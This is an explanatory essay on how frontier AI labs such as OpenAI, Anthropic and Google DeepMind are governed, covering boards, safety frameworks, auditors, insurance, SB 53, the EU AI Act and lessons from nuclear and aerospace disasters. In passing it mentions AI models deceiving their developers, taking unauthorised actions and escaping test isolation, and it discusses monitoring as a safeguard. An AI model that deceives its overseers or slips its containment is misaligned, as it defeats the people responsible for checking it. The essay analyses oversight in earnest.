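OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive and failed. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its independent directors owned no shares in the business. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

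OpenAI's board had the independence and legal authority to fire Sam Altman, but it gave the staff almost no explanation and had no successor ready. It appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous launch could face the same staff revolt.

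In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own framework would allow it. The committee's chair doesn't sit on the company's board, but nearly all the Foundation's other directors did at the time of the change.

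The committee relies on staff to tell it about dangers, and those staff have changed often. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that only two of the five technical staff on the original committee, formed 11 months earlier, still had similar jobs. Two heads of the team for catastrophic risks had left that post within a year. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether it had followed through.

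Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that, according to the company's prospectus, generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board.

The trust can lose that majority through a single vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the company went public, its board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. In October 2026 one of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

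According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust itself without the trustees' consent, although the required majority rises over time. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

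Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief its trustees regularly, and they can demand an outside review of its risk reports. But to stop a launch, they would normally have to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. The launch could happen before they finished this process.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. One reviews projects for safety and ethics, and another, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from very capable AI. Their members work for the company, so they should be well informed, but they can't overrule Google's management. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

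### Limits that a lab can rewrite

All three labs have a safety framework, a written policy that ties dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards. All three also take competitors' actions into account. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its own use of the safeguards might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones.

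GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, a single company couldn't put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research institute, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

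The new policy adds the argument that if a careful lab pauses while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace and the world may be less safe. This may be true, but every lab can make the same argument. Suppose five labs each create an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 9.6%. Each can point out that stopping alone would only reduce the total to about 7.8%. If all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 9.6%.

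Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will proceed whenever it finds its own arguments convincing. This is largely accurate, since under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, then promptly inform the board and the trust.

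As an exception, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already impose. This check applies when competitive pressure is probably strongest, but it is weakened because the safety officer also interprets the policy and so can influence whether the exception applies.

The policy still requires delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic must delay such a model if it has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. The second condition is hard to meet because it depends on every relevant competitor. If there were four, and each had an independent 80% chance of showing that its safeguards were strong, the chance that all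 four would is only 41%. If no lab has a clear lead and one competitor lacks strong safeguards, the policy doesn't require a delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

Even the definition of such a model is open to dispute. One sign would be that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was close to a doubling but too imprecise to show whether one had occurred. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before its share sale, so the policy is in use.

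Anthropic has also shown restraint beyond its written commitments. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive describes the company's recent steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A voluntary pause can protect the public as well as a compulsory one, but the people who chose it can end it. Pausing general release also doesn't by itself limit what Anthropic does with new models internally.

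### Auditors and insurers

No body inspects and grades all the frontier labs the way INPO does nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues propose using professional auditors instead, with four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge particular systems. At the highest level, they would know enough to rule out serious deception by the company. Current practice reaches the first level at best. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach the second soon, which would mean auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

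The difference matters because FTX also had auditors, who approved its accounts. A change to an AI model can also make audit findings misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a risk report, which is more than a quarter of the time between launches at OpenAI's recent pace.

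Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. That access should give them better information than a redacted report would, and Amodei wants a law requiring other labs to do the same. For now, the evaluators work at the company's invitation and have no general power to stop a launch.

Insurance could give labs a financial reason to accept inspection. Trout argues that it reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Suppose a safeguard would halve a lab's 2% annual chance of causing $1 billion of damage, cutting expected damage by $10 million a year. If the insurer doesn't lower the premium, it keeps that saving and the lab has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the insurer inspects the lab and cuts the premium by up to $10 million,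 the lab benefits.

Insurers don't always do this. Trout gives examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged box-ticking. He recommends legally requiring labs to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would ban a lab from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. The insurer would still have to price disasters that have never happened, and it couldn't cover one on the scale of a pandemic.

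### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law mainly stops a lab from breaking its current rules in secret. Anthropic handles these legal duties in a separate document and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

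Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The requirement is closer to accident reporting than to NASA's system for near misses, and an alert like OpenAI's in June 2026 might never reach the state.

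SB 53 bars labs from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a product engineer who notices a danger may have to rely on other laws. NASA's system, by contrast, takes reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics.

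A federal law could replace some of these rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticises a leaked Anthropic draft for how much state law it would have overridden.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The code calls for outside evaluation in many cases and protects workers who report problems to the EU's AI Office.

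Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or about $390 million for OpenAI on 2025 figures. It can also restrict or recall a model. In law, the Commission has independence, access to information and authority to stop. But its powers are only a few months old, and they can't keep a model off the market outside the EU.

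### How safeguards can weaken without anyone abandoning them

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that a lab could follow every safety procedure and still become less safe. Normalisation of deviance happens when people gradually come to accept departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

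Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then the burden of proof had shifted, and they had to show that the launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues emphasise that the managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe.

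The argument then identifies four causes of such drift in past disasters and looks for each of them at the labs.

| Cause | Earlier disaster | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe | People who want a delay have to justify it |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles with eroded seals kept returning safely | A release without a disaster makes the next one seem safe |
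| Information that doesn't reach decision-makers | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' findings may not influence launches |
| Loss of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's safety analysis of the 737 MAX | Labs write their own frameworks and judge whether they have followed them |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that the labs are especially exposed, because all four causes are present in young organisations whose products are hard to understand. Adding procedures won't solve this if the same managers control them. The researchers recommend that safety teams report to someone outside the management chain responsible for launches and have the authority to stop a launch. They also recommend that managers answer safety objections in writing and that labs require separate evidence of safety for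 each new model.

The three disasters illustrate how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that the evidence from the labs also fits another explanation, in which companies revise their rules as they learn. They suggest comparing the two explanations by looking at how safety frameworks change. Revisions should follow new safety information if labs are learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if they are drifting.

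Anthropic's revisions have both loosened and tightened its constraints. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied one of its security standards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to cover. In April 2026 it gave the trust new powers over outside reviews, but in July it reduced the group guaranteed to see its full risk reports from all staff with normal clearance to at least 200 people, or about 4% of its workforce by September.

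Anthropic's February 2026 change is the strongest evidence of drift, because the company gave competition as one of its reasons. But Anthropic announced and explained the change, whereas NASA's managers hadn't noticed how far their standards had slipped. OpenAI's record is mixed too. Its staff let a test continue after the June alert, but three months later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why a lab can't install a safety culture

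Robinson called for a change of culture as well as new rules. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that managers can't install a safety culture like an operating system. A good culture makes it acceptable for a junior employee to challenge a senior one. Whether the challenge changes anything depends on who has the power to decide and whether the company has already agreed to accept a short-term loss.

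Appointing an official critic may achieve little. In experiments where researchers told one team member to play devil's advocate, the effect was limited if the others knew the disagreement wasn't genuine. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, the company only appears to be examining itself. Documents can have the same problem if staff write them to satisfy a requirement and nobody uses them.

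Kroll and colleagues find a more promising example in the way Google and other technology companies keep their websites running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If the target is that a service works 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has been down that long, the team delays new features. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but the process makes this deliberately difficult, and they have to review the decision afterwards.

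A lab could set a similar limit on unauthorised actions by its AI agents, because it can count those actions, but not on a catastrophe that must not happen even once. Companies also lose money when their websites fail, so following the rule is in their own interest. When safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside the company.

A strong programme can also fail if leaders make exceptions under pressure. The US Navy cut short maintenance on the submarine *Scorpion*, including work for the SUBSAFE safety programme, to return it to service sooner. The submarine sank in 1968, but experts still dispute the cause, so the missing work may not have been to blame.

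### Running a lab like a nuclear plant

Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that Robinson wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". This is more concrete than a call for better culture.

This would put a lab that acted alone at a large disadvantage. At the pace METR measured, if approval took a year, its rivals' newest models would have time horizons about ten times as long. A national law would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. American electricity companies ordered almost no new reactors for three decades after Three Mile Island and kept burning coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Stricter regulation was only one of several reasons for this, but the example suggests that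 caution about one technology can prolong the harm from another.

Nuclear inspectors also have advantages that nobody at an AI lab has. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and can refuse a licence or order a shutdown. The inspectors know more about how their technology fails, and they can read a reactor's temperature and pressure from instruments. Even so, the operators at Three Mile Island faced a combination of faults that their training hadn't covered.

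Labs could adopt some of the redundancy without waiting for that knowledge. Even without knowing exactly how an agent would escape, a lab can isolate a test from the internet, have a separate team monitor it, and stop if either safeguard seems to be failing. The layers have to be independent of each other, as with Asilomar's two barriers. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the risk assessment in its August *Risk Report* (2026). That review shouldn't count as a separate layer, because the report is about Claude models.

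### Which practices carry over

The table tests the labs' version of each practice for the three things that stopping a danger seems to require.

| Practice | Version at the labs | Independent of executives? | Well informed? | Can stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controls | Monitoring of agents, rules for pausing | No | Yes | Yes, unless executives overrule them |
| Boards that can replace the founder | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust | Partly | Partly | In law, but staff or shareholders may resist |
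| Peer inspection | Outside testers, embedded evaluators | Partly | Increasingly | No |
| Incident reporting | Reports to California and the EU | Yes | Mostly after harm | The EU can act on them, California's law gives no such power |
| Permission before launch | US government requests about particular models | Yes | Partly | Tried in 2026, without a settled procedure |
| Separate custody | None | – | – | – |

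Management controls are the easiest of these practices for frontier labs to adopt. OpenAI needed nobody else's permission to adopt its rules for pausing when staff are in doubt, and other labs could do the same. Such rules work only while executives support them.

Inspection, incident reporting and insurance need a regulator to enforce them. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, had little success at Peach Bottom until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant, and an evaluator who can only publish a report is in a similar position. A regulator can also impose the same delay on every lab, which weakens the excuse that a rival would go ahead anyway.

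Separate custody has no tested equivalent at frontier labs. LedgerX's customers were safe partly because a custodian could hold their coins until the customers needed them. A custodian could hold a finished model's weights until an outside body approved its release. But the lab's researchers would want to use the model in the meantime, and some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened inside the labs before release.
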